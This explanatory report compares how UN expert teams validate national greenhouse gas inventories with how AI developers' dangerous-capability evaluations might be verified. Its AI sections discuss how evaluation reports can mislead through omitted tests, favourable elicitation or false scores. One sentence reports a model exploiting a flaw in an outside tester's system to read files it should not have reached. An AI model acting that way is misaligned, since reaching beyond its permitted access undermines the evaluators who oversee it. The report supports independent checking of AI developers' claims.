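# Lessons from climate inventory review for verifying AI developers' safety evaluations

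## What countries and AI developers report about themselves, and why it is doubted

Nearly every country estimates its own greenhouse gas emissions and sends the estimate to the United Nations. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test those models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. In both cases, whoever writes the report knows far more than its readers and often stands to gain if the report is reassuring. Governments have worked since 1992 on rules and reviews to make emissions reports credible, and some of them might be useful for AI.

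### The national inventory

A national inventory is a country's own estimate of the greenhouse gases that human activity emits and removes in a year, listed by source and by gas. Compilers calculate most of it rather than measure it. They multiply the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned (the activity data), by an emission factor, the emissions assumed for each unit of that activity. In most developed countries, carbon dioxide from energy use dominates the total, and compilers usually start from self-reported fuel consumption to estimate it, according to the US National Research Council's *Verifying Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2010). They generally know the fuel's weight or volume but have to infer its carbon content.

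Compiling a national climate inventory is a large job. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency is responsible for the inventory, but it draws on the departments of Energy, Agriculture, Commerce and Defense, on contractors and on universities. Compilers follow guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Each country then submits its report to the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in Bonn, which publishes it (UNFCCC, *National Reports* page). Under the present rules, a submission consists of a written document on methods, trends and revisions, and a set of standard tables of figures (UNFCCC, *National Inventory Reports* page).

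### How the duty to report grew

The 1992 convention required every member to report, but on very unequal terms. The countries listed in its Annex I, essentially the developed countries at the time, eventually had to submit a full inventory every year, by 15 April according to the UNFCCC secretariat. Yearly expert review of each of these inventories has been mandatory since 2003 (UNFCCC, 2013). Developing countries reported from time to time, often only when international funding paid for the work. They could leave out trends over time and descriptions of their methods, and nobody reviewed their inventories. In 2010 the National Research Council found that most of them had submitted just one inventory.

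The Kyoto Protocol, a treaty under the convention, covered the years 2008 to 2020 and kept the distinction between developed and developing countries. Only developed countries committed to cutting emissions (Perugini, Pellis and colleagues, 2021, *Emerging reporting and verification needs under the Paris Agreement*). A developed country's inventory now showed whether it had kept its commitment, which gave its government a reason to prefer low numbers.

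The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the two lists. Every party now sets its own target and reports. Article 13, quoted in *Elaborating the Paris Agreement* (Goodwin and Kizzier, 2018), allows flexibility for developing countries that need it "in the light of their capacities". Reports are due every two years, and developed countries still supply inventory figures annually. For many governments this was close to a first attempt. When Perugini and colleagues wrote, 91 developing countries had never submitted one of the two-yearly update reports that the older rules called for. The first Paris reports were due at the end of 2024, although the least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion. The second round is due by 31 December 2026, and Colombia submitted the first report of that round on 8 August (UNFCCC, *Colombia becomes first country to submit its second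 Biennial Transparency Report*, 2026).

The United States, one of the largest emitters, left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline. It will also leave the convention on 27 February 2027, according to a formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). A country's duty to file an inventory ends with its membership.

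### Safety evaluations, frameworks and model reports

A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions with images, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Human experts averaged 0.221 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from the US company Anthropic, scored 0.58, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). "System card" is a common name for a model report, the document in which a developer publishes a model's evaluation results. This one is more than 200 pages long and covers many topics besides biology, including cyberattack skills and honesty.

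A score has consequences only through the developer's safety framework, a written policy that links evaluation results to the safeguards the developer will apply. Under Anthropic's framework, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold (for "chemical and biological") if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic counts a virology score at or above the experts' average as a notable sign of such ability. Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks about acquiring a pathogen, passing the mark of 0.80. It fell well short on a test of designing DNA that evades gene-synthesis companies' screening, where it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and chose to treat it as though it did. The resulting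 safeguards include automated filters on conversations, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the model.

A model reaches a higher threshold, CB-2, if it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not, citing weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, among other failings. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence, pointed out that the human trials behind this judgement may involve fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic reached the same verdict on the successor model, Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that outsiders could not tell what higher number would have changed the decision. A reader may therefore accept every figure in a model report and still be unable to test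 the conclusion drawn from those figures.

### Grounds for doubt

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. This is understandable, since the developer has the model, the computers and the staff who know the model best, but it means readers have to rely on a company that has a product to sell.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, looked at what other industries did in a similar position. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers contribute their expertise and someone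 independent checks their claims.

Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the motives of oil and tobacco firms to AI companies. The two histories show that firms with private knowledge and a commercial interest have misled the public for decades, but they are not evidence about any AI developer's conduct. Developers also publish findings that count against them. In the Mythos 5.1 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's system to read files it should not have reached. Such admissions are some reason for trust, but an outsider cannot tell from them how many other unwelcome findings there were.

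People doubt governments' reports for a similar reason. A ministry that has promised to cut emissions also compiles, or pays for, the figures that show whether it did.

### Four ways a self-report can mislead

A report can be wrong in several ways, which call for different remedies. The examples below illustrate them, and including a real case is not an accusation of bad faith.

*Honest error* is the most ordinary fault. China has well-developed statistical methods, yet its estimates of carbon dioxide from coal change often, and Perugini and colleagues read the large anomalies between revisions as a sign of high uncertainty. Some error is unavoidable, and the amount varies greatly by subject. In the European inventory they examined, which also covered the United Kingdom and Iceland, the uncertainty was 1.1 percent for energy and 47 percent for agriculture. AI developers' results can also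 contain honest errors. Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring in the test of designing DNA that evades screening may reject some approaches that could work and pass some designs that would not yield a functioning virus. A published score may therefore be unintentionally too low or too high.

*Omission* leaves a gap that readers may not be able to see. Fourteen governments that owed a first report under the Paris Agreement had still not sent one by 31 May 2026, seventeen months after the deadline, according to the UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* (2026). A missing test is much harder to spot than a missing country, which anyone can find by checking the list of members. If a developer ran six evaluations of a model's skill at cyberattacks, got one alarming result and published only the other five, readers would not know to ask for the sixth unless a rule had specified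 in advance which tests the report must contain. Announced gaps do less harm because readers can allow for them. Anthropic, for example, states that it may skip its most laborious trials for models that do not push the frontier.

With a *favourable choice of method*, every number is true and the rules permit the calculation, but the reporter has picked the method that makes its results look better. Forests are the clearest example in climate reporting. A country counts the carbon dioxide absorbed by its "managed land", and within a broad definition each country decides which land is managed. A government could therefore include forest that would have grown anyway and report lower net emissions. Worldwide, the total from national inventories differs from that of a set of global land-use models by around 4 to 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Perugini and colleagues attribute most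 of this gap to differing definitions of what counts as human-caused. The gap reflects how much definitions matter, but it doesn't measure how many governments chose theirs for advantage.

For an AI model, the corresponding choice is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort that testers use to bring out its full ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse many test questions, and so score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. A developer that wanted a low score could test that version and report the result accurately. Anthropic met this problem with Mythos 5.1 and took several of its scores from an earlier version without the trained refusals. Smaller choices can matter too. When the company updated its software for the virology test, the score of one older model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of another, Claude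 Mythos 5, rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Both remain far above the human experts, and Anthropic regards the shifts as unimportant.

*Falsehood* means reporting a figure that the reporter knows is wrong. In one invented example, a ministry knows that its power stations burned 12 million tonnes of coal but reports 10 million. In another, a developer's model scores 0.58 on the virology test, but the developer reports 0.20, a little under the experts' average.

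### Validation and verification

Validating a report means checking it against the rules for preparing it, while verifying it means checking it against independent evidence about what it describes.

If the ministry that entered 10 million tonnes of coal uses an emission factor of 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal, it reports 24 million tonnes of emissions. A reviewer who validates the report checks that the ministry filled in the coal category, documented the factor, multiplied correctly and used the same method as in earlier years. The report can pass all these checks even if the true figure is 28.8 million tonnes. Finding the missing 4.8 million tonnes requires evidence from outside the report, such as sales records from the mines and foreign suppliers that delivered the coal, or measurements of carbon dioxide in the air downwind.

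The developer that reported 0.20 could pass in the same way. Its model report might name the model version, describe the test properly and draw the conclusion its safety framework prescribes for a score below the experts' average. Verification would require an assessor independent of the developer to get access to the model and rerun the test.

The international reviews of inventories have been mostly validation. The National Research Council found that review teams check whether a country used correct methods and suitable data sources, but do not rebuild the inventory or test it against independent data. The teams do compare some national statistics with figures from bodies such as the International Energy Agency. This is a step towards verification only if the agency did not get its figures from the same national office. Writers on climate policy use "validation" and "verification" loosely.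 Perugini and colleagues, for example, describe the UN reviews as verification at the international level, although the reviewers they describe check that countries have followed the guidelines.

Verification is also imperfect, because independent evidence may cover something slightly different from the report. Air crosses borders, and an outside assessor may receive a different version of the model or be less skilled at eliciting its capabilities than the developer's own staff. A mismatch between the evidence and the report also doesn't reveal its cause. Perugini and colleagues cite atmospheric studies that detected under-reporting of HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases, in Europe and China. The measurements would show the same shortfall whether a compiler had used a poor emission factor, left out a source or lied.

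For both emissions and AI, whether outside checking works depends on which check is used and which of the four faults it is meant to catch.

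## How the rules for a national emissions inventory work

Anyone who validates a report needs detailed rules to check it against. For inventories, these are the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, which every country in the Paris Agreement must follow. The first of their five volumes covers questions common to the whole inventory, and the others cover energy, industry, land use (including farming) and waste. For each kind of source, such as cement production or landfill, the guidelines give calculation methods and usually default figures for countries that have none of their own.

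### The basic formula

Most estimates rest on one equation, which the IPCC (2008) gives in its short introduction to the guidelines:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Cement is a convenient example. Manufacturers heat limestone in a kiln to make clinker, hard lumps that they later grind into cement. The heat splits the limestone, which is mostly calcium carbonate, into lime and carbon dioxide. Suppose a country makes 10 million tonnes of clinker in a year. The default factor in the 2006 guidelines is 0.52 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, so the compiler reports

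10 million × 0.52 = 5.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The fuel that heats the kiln causes further emissions, which the compiler enters under energy.

*Industrial Processes and Product Use (IPPU)*, a set of training slides for compilers (Shermanau and Hanle, 2024), shows how the default factor follows from chemistry and two assumptions. The first is that clinker is 65 percent lime. Calcium carbonate is 56.03 percent lime and 43.97 percent carbon dioxide by weight. For each tonne of clinker, a kiln therefore needs 0.65 ÷ 0.5603 = 1.16 tonnes of calcium carbonate, which releases 1.16 × 0.4397 = 0.51 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The second assumption is that dust that escapes from the kiln after giving off its carbon dioxide, and never becomes clinker, adds 2 percent to emissions. This brings the factor to 0.52.

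The chemistry is the same everywhere, but the assumptions are conventions, and other rule-makers use slightly different figures. For individual plants, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) uses a basic factor of 0.525, which would give 5.25 million tonnes.

The formula splits each estimate into two published numbers, so anyone can repeat the multiplication and honest errors are easier to find. It makes deliberately falsifying an estimate only a little harder, because a ministry can still multiply a false tonnage by the correct factor.

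### Three tiers of method

The guidelines offer three tiers of methods for most sources. Tier 1 combines default factors with readily available statistics. Tier 2 needs country-specific information, and tier 3 usually needs detailed models or data from individual plants.

A tier 1 compiler may not know how much clinker the country made, so they start from cement production. The guidelines allow the compiler to assume that cement is 75 percent clinker if manufacturers blend much of it with other materials, or 95 percent if nearly all of it is ordinary Portland cement. The compiler then subtracts imported clinker and adds exported clinker, because emissions count toward the country where the clinker was made. With 13.3 million tonnes of cement and no trade in clinker, the 75 percent assumption gives the 10 million tonnes of clinker in the example. The 95 percent assumption gives 12.6 million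 tonnes of clinker and about 6.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the compiler's judgement about the type of cement can raise the estimate by more than a quarter.

At tier 2, the compiler collects clinker output and lime content from the industry. Under older IPCC guidance on cement, the emission factor before any correction for dust is the lime share multiplied by 0.785. Suppose the plants confirm the 10 million tonnes but find an average lime content of 63 percent. With a dust correction of 1.02, the factor becomes 0.63 × 0.785 × 1.02 = 0.504, and estimated emissions fall to 5.04 million tonnes.

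Lost dust can affect an emissions estimate more than the clinker's lime content does. One of Shermanau and Hanle's exercises describes an invented plant where the lost dust weighs about 12 percent as much as the clinker, which makes the correction roughly 10.5 percent instead of 2 percent. If that correction applied to all the country's kilns, and its clinker had the default lime content, emissions would be 5.64 million tonnes.

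A tier 3 compiler counts the carbonates that go into the kilns. If plants used 11.47 million tonnes of pure limestone and heated it completely, they released 11.47 × 0.4397 = 5.04 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the same as the tier 2 result. But tier 3 also includes carbon in other raw materials, such as kerogen, the organic matter in some rocks. If the raw materials also contained 50,000 tonnes of kerogen, at 77 percent carbon and 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of carbon, this would add 0.14 million tonnes. The total would be 5.18 million tonnes, close to the tier 1 figure.

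So a higher tier can raise or lower an estimate. It is meant to reduce honest error, and inventory experts generally consider tiers 2 and 3 more accurate. But it also gives a country more room to choose a favourable method, because an outsider can recognise a default factor immediately but cannot easily check the lime content of a particular country's clinker. The Paris rules therefore require a country to explain its national methods and data in the written part of the inventory.

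### Combining two uncertain numbers

Neither input is exact. Suppose that the clinker tonnage is uncertain by 3 percent and the emission factor by 4 percent. The simplest method in the guidelines squares the two percentages, adds them and takes the square root:

√(3² + 4²) = 5 percent

The estimate is then 5.2 million tonnes, give or take 0.26 million, or 5 percent. The combined uncertainty is less than 3 + 4 = 7 percent because two independent errors are unlikely to both be large in the same direction. If better measurements cut the factor's uncertainty to 1 percent, the combined figure would fall only to 3.2 percent, because the tonnage would still be uncertain by 3 percent.

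The compiler combines different sources by applying the same procedure to their uncertainties in tonnes. If the country's only other source emits 20 million tonnes, with an uncertainty of 10 percent, or 2 million tonnes, then the total of 25.2 million tonnes has an uncertainty of √(0.26² + 2²) = 2.02 million tonnes, about 8 percent. Removing all uncertainty about cement emissions would reduce this only to 2 million tonnes.

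The method assumes that errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and it works poorly when errors are linked across datasets or years, according to the GHG Institute, a training body for emissions accounting. Many national statistics have no measured uncertainty range, so compilers rely on expert judgement instead. UNFCCC's *BTR Review Training* (2023), a course for people who review reports under the Paris Agreement, warns that such judgements are subjective and that uncertainty figures may not be comparable between countries.

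Countries must publish uncertainties for at least the first and latest years of the inventory. These show readers how large an honest error might be, but they don't protect against omissions or false figures. A source that the compiler left out has no error range, and the compiler can give a false figure a plausible one.

### Better methods for the largest sources

Using Tier 3 for every source would be very expensive, so the guidelines concentrate effort on key categories, the sources and sinks with the most influence on the inventory. The compiler lists categories from largest to smallest and marks each as key until the marked categories make up 95 percent of emissions. The 95 percent threshold is based on a study of several inventories and is meant to cover 90 percent of the uncertainty. A category can also qualify because its emissions are changing fast or are particularly uncertain.

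In a sample table from UNFCCC's *GHG Inventory Review Training Course*, road transport ranks first, with 22 percent of the country's emissions. Cement ranks twelfth, with about 2 percent, and brings the running total to 84 percent. Lime production is further down, where the running total is about 94 percent, and still counts as a key category.

Cement is a key category for most countries, so the tier 1 estimate of 5.2 million tonnes would not normally be good enough. The compiler should use tier 2 or 3, or explain in writing why the country could not, for example because it lacked the data. Developing countries with limited capacity may stop their list of key categories at 85 percent instead of 95. In the sample table, lime production would then drop off the list, and its compiler could stay with tier 1.

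This rule mainly makes it harder for a country to choose a method because it gives a favourable result, since the country cannot freely keep a crude default for a large source. But a compiler can get round the rule by dividing one large category into many small ones, each of which may fall below the threshold for a key category. The guidelines suggest how finely to divide categories, but countries may depart from the suggestion if they document what they did. They should not go back to a simpler method merely because a category has stopped being key.

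### Common tables and empty cells

Countries enter their results for each year in a set of 49 common reporting tables. Software adds up the figures from the detailed tables to fill in the sector tables and then the national totals. Standard categories make it possible to combine inventories from very different countries. UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025) draws on more than 100 first reports under the Paris Agreement. It uses data from a subset of countries with 69 percent of global emissions in 2021 to show that emissions had risen since 2005.

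The software also divides reported emissions by reported activity to get the implied emission factor, which is 0.504 in the tier 2 example. If a country reported 10 million tonnes of clinker but only 4.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the factor would be 0.44, and a reviewer would ask why it was so low. It would imply that the clinker was at most 56 percent lime, unless some of the lime came from a material other than carbonate. Reviewers can readily find calculation errors and unusual emission factors this way. They would not detect a ministry entering 9 million tonnes of clinker instead of 10, because reported emissions would fall in proportion and the implied factor would stay at 0.52.

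Compilers may not leave a required cell blank and should not enter zero for a small source. Where there is no figure, they enter one of six notation keys.

| Key | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Not occurring | The country has no cement kilns |
| NE | Not estimated | Kilns exist, but the compiler has no estimate of their emissions |
| NA | Not applicable | Kilns exist but do not emit the gas in question |
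| IE | Included elsewhere | The compiler counted the emissions under another heading |
| C | Confidential | The figure would reveal one company's output |
| FX | Flexibility | A developing country is using an allowance for limited capacity |

Where the guidelines contain a method for a source, a country may report the source as "not estimated" only if its likely emissions are below 0.05 percent of the national total without land use, or below 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower. Together, all the sources it leaves out on this ground must stay below 0.1 percent of that total. For a country that emits 100 million tonnes, the limits are 50,000 tonnes for any single source and 100,000 tonnes for all of them. Developing countries that need flexibility may use limits twice as high.

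These rules are meant to expose omissions. Because the list of cells is agreed, a missing estimate shows up as a gap with a stated reason. Readers of a model report have no such list to show them that a developer has withheld a sixth cyberattack test. The entry "not occurring" can still hide an omission, because it looks like a complete answer. In one UNFCCC exercise, a country's written document lists emissions from certain solvents as "not estimated", but its tables list them as "not occurring". The solvents' users had told the compiler that their use was "very limited or non-existent". A reviewer can catch that contradiction, but if the compiler had entered "not occurring" in both places, only someone who knew the industry would have noticed the problem.

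### Revising the past

An inventory normally covers every year from 1990 through a final year no more than two years before submission. When a compiler changes a method or finds better data, the rules call for recalculating the earlier years too.

The clinker example shows why. Suppose the country made 8 million tonnes of clinker in 1990 and used the default factor to report 4.16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for that year. It now uses the tier 2 factor and reports 5.04 million tonnes for the latest year. If it left the 1990 figure unchanged, emissions would appear to have grown by 21 percent, even though clinker production grew by 25 percent and the process stayed the same. Applying the new factor to both years gives 4.04 and 5.04 million tonnes, so emissions also grow by 25 percent.

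Without recalculation, a government with a target measured from a past year could gain four percentage points by changing how it calculates emissions. Recalculation makes it harder to benefit from choosing a favourable method, and it also applies corrections of honest errors to the whole series. Small revisions can be simple. In a UNFCCC exercise, a country stops assuming that 0.5 percent of the carbon in natural gas escapes oxidation during ammonia production. Its estimates rise by 0.2 percent in every year shown, so the trend hardly changes, and a short table of old and new figures is enough to explain the revision.

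The data needed for a newer method may not exist for earlier years, however. If plants began measuring lime content in 2010, nobody can go back and measure it for 1990. A compiler may then compare the two methods' results in years when both are available and use that relationship to estimate the earlier years. The compiler may also interpolate or use substitute statistics. The rules also allow different methods for different years if the industry itself changed. One sample country uses tier 1 for aluminium emissions in the 1990s and tier 2 from 2000, because the plants had been modernised and the newer method did not suit the older technology. This is reasonable, but it depends on the country's own account of its industry. Developing countries that need flexibility can also report a shorter series, covering the reference period of their target and every year from 2020.

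### Internal checks and five criteria

A country should check its own inventory before anyone abroad sees it. In quality control, compilers routinely check calculations, data handling, completeness and records as they work. Quality assurance is a review of the finished inventory by people who took no part in compiling it. In an IPCC sample timetable for a well-established system, compilation runs from June to October and the longer review phase lasts until April.

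Each country must have a written plan for these checks, although developing countries with limited capacity need only aim to have one. Internal checks mostly catch honest errors. They also make it a little harder to report a false figure, because doing so requires supporting records and colleagues who do not object, though those colleagues may all work for the same government.

The checks serve five quality criteria. The breaches in the table below come from exercises in the UNFCCC training course.

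| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a breach | Fault it mainly hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough documentation for outsiders to understand how the compiler reached the figures | No source for the amount of solid fuel used in the cement industry | Favourable choice of method, falsehood |
| Accuracy | No overestimate or underestimate, so far as anyone can judge | A mostly warm country applies a cool-climate factor to its farmed organic soils | Honest error |
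| Completeness | Estimates for all relevant sources, sinks and gases, or a documented reason for a gap | No estimate of nitrous oxide from pig manure in one year | Omission |
| Consistency | Differences between years reflect real changes in emissions | Tier 1 for lead production up to 2000 and tier 2 afterwards | Favourable choice of method |
| Comparability | Standard categories and tables, so that readers can compare countries | All iron and steel emissions appear under energy, including those that belong under industry | Honest error, favourable choice of method |

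An inventory estimate counts as "accurate" if its compiler used the best available data and removed every known bias, even if a later measurement shows that the estimate was 10 percent too low. This is sensible, since nobody can require a compiler to know the true figure, but it makes "accurate" a weaker claim than most readers would expect. The criterion also rules out deliberately overestimating emissions to be on the safe side.

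### Who writes the rules

More than 250 people wrote the 2006 guidelines. The IPCC chose them from nominees put forward by governments and international organisations, seeking geographic spread and expertise on every kind of source. Experts reviewed the draft first alone and then with governments, submitting over 6,000 comments in total across the two rounds. The IPCC, whose members are governments, adopted the text in Mauritius in April 2006.

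The countries that must follow the rules can influence them at several points. They nominate authors, comment on drafts and, as members of the IPCC, jointly adopt the final text. In the UN climate negotiations, they decide which edition is compulsory, which countries may use flexibility and how small a source must be before a country can leave it out. Where the negotiated rules and the guidelines differ, the negotiated rules prevail. No single government can rewrite a default factor to suit itself, which makes it harder to choose a method that favours it, but governments acting together can still leave convenient options open.

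The rules change slowly. In 2002 the parties to the climate convention asked for an update of the 1996 guidelines. The new edition was ready in 2006, but developed countries were still using the old one in 2008 while negotiators considered the change. In April 2014 the IPCC approved a technical assessment of whether its guidelines needed another update. A survey and four expert meetings in 2015 and 2016 produced plenty of new evidence, especially on emission factors. This led to the *2019 Refinement*, which supplements the 2006 guidelines without replacing them. Its use is optional under the Paris Agreement, so the compulsory text is now twenty years old. The slow process leaves outdated factors in place, but it also prevents a government from getting a rule changed just before an awkward report is due.

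### Do the permitted choices spoil comparison?

Herman (2024), in *Doomed to fail?*, examined figures from 43 parties for 1990 to 2021 and argued that inventories are not readily comparable even among developed countries. Herman's main complaint was that countries use different global warming potentials, the numbers that convert other gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The IPCC revises these numbers as the science improves, and countries have adopted the revisions at different times. Among countries that used the standard 100-year values in their latest inventories, 47 percent took them from the IPCC's fifth assessment report, 26 percent from the fourth and 25 percent from the second. A million tonnes of methane counts as 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide under the second report and 28 million under the fifth.

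Herman also found an almost perfect correlation between countries' carbon dioxide emissions and their total emissions. Because the countries' industries differ so much, Herman suspected that they were not tracking other gases uniformly. This evidence is weaker, because carbon dioxide makes up about three-quarters of the world total and the two figures would correlate closely even if every country measured methane perfectly.

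The Paris rules address much of the complaint about conversion. All parties must now use the 100-year global warming potentials from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report when they add gases together. They must also report each gas in tonnes, so any reader can redo the conversion. Herman's data end before the first reports under these rules were due.

Countries can still choose their tier, so two with identical cement industries could report 5.2 and 5.04 million tonnes because one used the default and the other measured its lime. The usual defence, given in the UNFCCC course, is that a country may use its own method if it suits national circumstances better, agrees with the guidelines and is explained. Requiring every country to use tier 1 would make inventories easier to compare but less accurate. For cement, allowing the choice seems better, because the gap is about 3 percent and the documents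 show where it comes from.

### Where the rules work badly

Emissions from land use are much harder to estimate. A forest has no obvious equivalent of a tonne of clinker, so compilers often estimate the change in its carbon stock instead. That change can be tiny compared with the stock. Suppose a country's forests held 1,000 million tonnes of carbon at one survey and 1,005 million at the next. If each figure is uncertain by 1 percent and the errors are independent, the gain of 5 million tonnes is uncertain by about 14 million, so the compiler cannot tell whether the forests absorbed or released carbon. Surveying the same plots each time would help because some of the errors would cancel.

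Compilers also need a way to separate human effects from natural ones. Forests grow, burn and decay with or without people, so the guidelines count everything that happens on managed land as human-caused. *Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019), a chapter of the *2019 Refinement*, keeps this approach and its assumption that natural ups and downs average out over time. That may be fair over several decades, but a bad fire season can dominate the figures for a single year. Each country also decides which of its land is managed, so it can make a favourable choice of method at the very first step.

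Countries may also choose among several approaches to counting the carbon in timber, which stays stored in buildings for decades. When a power station burns wood, countries leave the carbon dioxide out of their energy total to avoid counting it twice, because the land-use tables should already include the carbon lost at harvest. An error in the forest estimate can therefore make wood-fired electricity look cleaner than it is.

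The 2019 chapter partly addresses the problem of fires and other natural disturbances by letting countries split their managed-land figure into a human part and a natural part. The split is optional, which makes countries that use it harder to compare with those that do not. Countries that use it should still report the undivided total and explain their method, so that readers can see how much the split changed.

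## How expert teams review an inventory

An expert review team is an international group of specialists that checks a country's report against the rules for preparing it. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both rely on such teams, and the review steps are much the same under both. When a country cannot justify a number, Paris reviewers can only recommend that the country correct it, whereas Kyoto reviewers could replace it with a cautious estimate of their own.

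### Who the reviewers are

Governments, and sometimes intergovernmental organisations, nominate experts to a roster. For each report, the UNFCCC secretariat picks from it a team whose combined expertise covers every significant part of the inventory, such as energy, industry and land use. It tries to balance experts from developed and developing countries and to include someone who speaks a language of the country under review. The experts serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

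Under the Kyoto review rules, which the UNFCCC published in 2005, a team could not include nationals of the country under review or anyone that country had nominated or funded. The Paris rules, in UNFCCC (2018), do not repeat this restriction in their section on choosing teams. Both sets of rules forbid the same team to review a country twice in a row. A team is therefore fairly independent of the country it reviews, but not of governments in general, because governments nominate nearly everyone on the roster.

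Reviewers under the Paris Agreement must complete a training programme before they serve. Under the Kyoto Protocol, experts could skip the course but still had to pass a similar assessment. Each team has two lead reviewers, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The lead reviewers plan the work, pass the team's questions to the country under review and make sure the team follows the guidelines. The whole team is responsible for the final report.

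### One review from start to finish

Suppose the country in the cement example reports 10 million tonnes of clinker but only 4.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The review starts with a check for gaps. Under Kyoto, the team and the secretariat had four weeks to determine whether the country had sent both the tables and the written document, covered every source and gas, and explained each empty cell with a notation key. They also looked for any missing source that had made up at least 7 percent of the country's emissions when the country last reported it. The cement entry passes this check because the country has filled it in.

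Next, the secretariat runs the same set of data comparisons on every country's tables. In an older procedure (UNFCCC, 2002), this was a separate stage between the initial check and the review of each country. A later decision (UNFCCC, 2014) called for a group of experienced lead reviewers to assess the results.

In its 2025 checks, the secretariat compared implied emission factors across developed countries and flagged any more than two standard deviations from the median, according to UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2025). If the median for clinker were 0.52 and the standard deviation 0.015, the normal range would run from 0.49 to 0.55, and the country's 0.44 would be flagged. But a few outliers can widen the range. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the range would run from 0.42 to 0.62, and 0.44 would not be flagged.

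Another comparison is between years. The secretariat calculates how far each yearly change in emissions lies from the average change, measured in standard deviations (the z-score), and flags scores beyond 3 in either direction. Suppose the country's cement emissions usually rise by 0.03 million tonnes a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15 million. If they fell from 5.0 to 4.4 million tonnes in one year, the z-score would be

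(−0.6 − 0.03) ÷ 0.15 = −4.2

and the fall would appear on the list. If the country had used 0.44 in every year, there would be no sudden fall, and only the comparison with other countries could reveal the problem.

The Kyoto rules also told teams to compare activity data with authoritative outside sources "if feasible". This check is the most likely to expose a ministry that reports too little clinker. But when teams needed international data to correct an estimate, the rules favoured data that countries had originally produced themselves. Reviewers could therefore end up using a false national statistic that an international organisation had republished.

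The team then sends the country its questions. Under the Paris Agreement, it should do so at least four weeks before the review week, when the members do most of their work together. The team may ask for more information during that week and must give the country a draft list of improvements at the end. A written report follows.

| Step | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Team raises problems | Full list within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date | First questions at least four weeks before the review week |
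| Country replies | Within six weeks | Within two weeks of a request |
| Team sends a draft report | Within eight weeks of the reply | Within two months of the review week |
| Country comments | Within four weeks | Within one month |
| Team finishes the report | Within four weeks | Within one month |
| Limit for the whole review | One year from the due date | 12 months from the start of the review |

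Developing countries that need flexibility under the Paris rules have three weeks to answer the review team's questions and three months to comment on the draft report. The secretariat publishes the final report on the UNFCCC website. Other governments can then question the country under review, first in writing and later at a session streamed online.

### What would explain a factor of 0.44

The team would first ask whether the 10 million tonnes are really clinker. If a compiler entered cement production by mistake, and the cement was 85 percent clinker, the plants made about 8.5 million tonnes of clinker. Dividing 4.4 by 8.5 gives a factor of 0.52. The country would correct the tonnage, and its emissions would stay the same.

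Another possible answer is that the kilns use blast-furnace slag, a by-product of ironmaking that contains lime but gives off no carbon dioxide in the kiln. With the usual 2 percent correction for dust, a factor of 0.44 means lime from limestone makes up about 55 percent of the clinker. If the clinker is 65 percent lime, slag must supply the other 10 percentage points, or 1 million tonnes of lime. If the slag is 40 percent lime, the kilns would need 2.5 million tonnes of it. The team can ask for the plants' records of slag use and check whether the country's ironworks, plus any imports, could have supplied that much.

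The country may also admit an error and send a revised estimate. For example, it could use the default factor and report 5.2 million tonnes, or supply laboratory results showing a lime content of 63 percent and report 5.04 million tonnes.

A country that calls 0.44 a "national factor" has to document how it arrived at that number, so the team should not accept the label alone. If the evidence would reveal one company's business secrets, the government can give it to the reviewers in confidence, and they must keep it secret even after the review ends.

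Under the Kyoto rules, if a country failed to provide the information needed to judge an estimate, the team had to assume that the estimate did not follow the guidelines. The country had to show that it had calculated the 0.44 figure properly, so reviewers did not have to prove it wrong.

### In-country, centralised and desk reviews

The members of a team can work in one of three ways:

- For an *in-country review*, they travel to the country and can question the people who compiled the inventory.
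- For a *centralised review*, they meet in one place, often to review several countries.
- For a *desk review*, they work remotely from their own countries.

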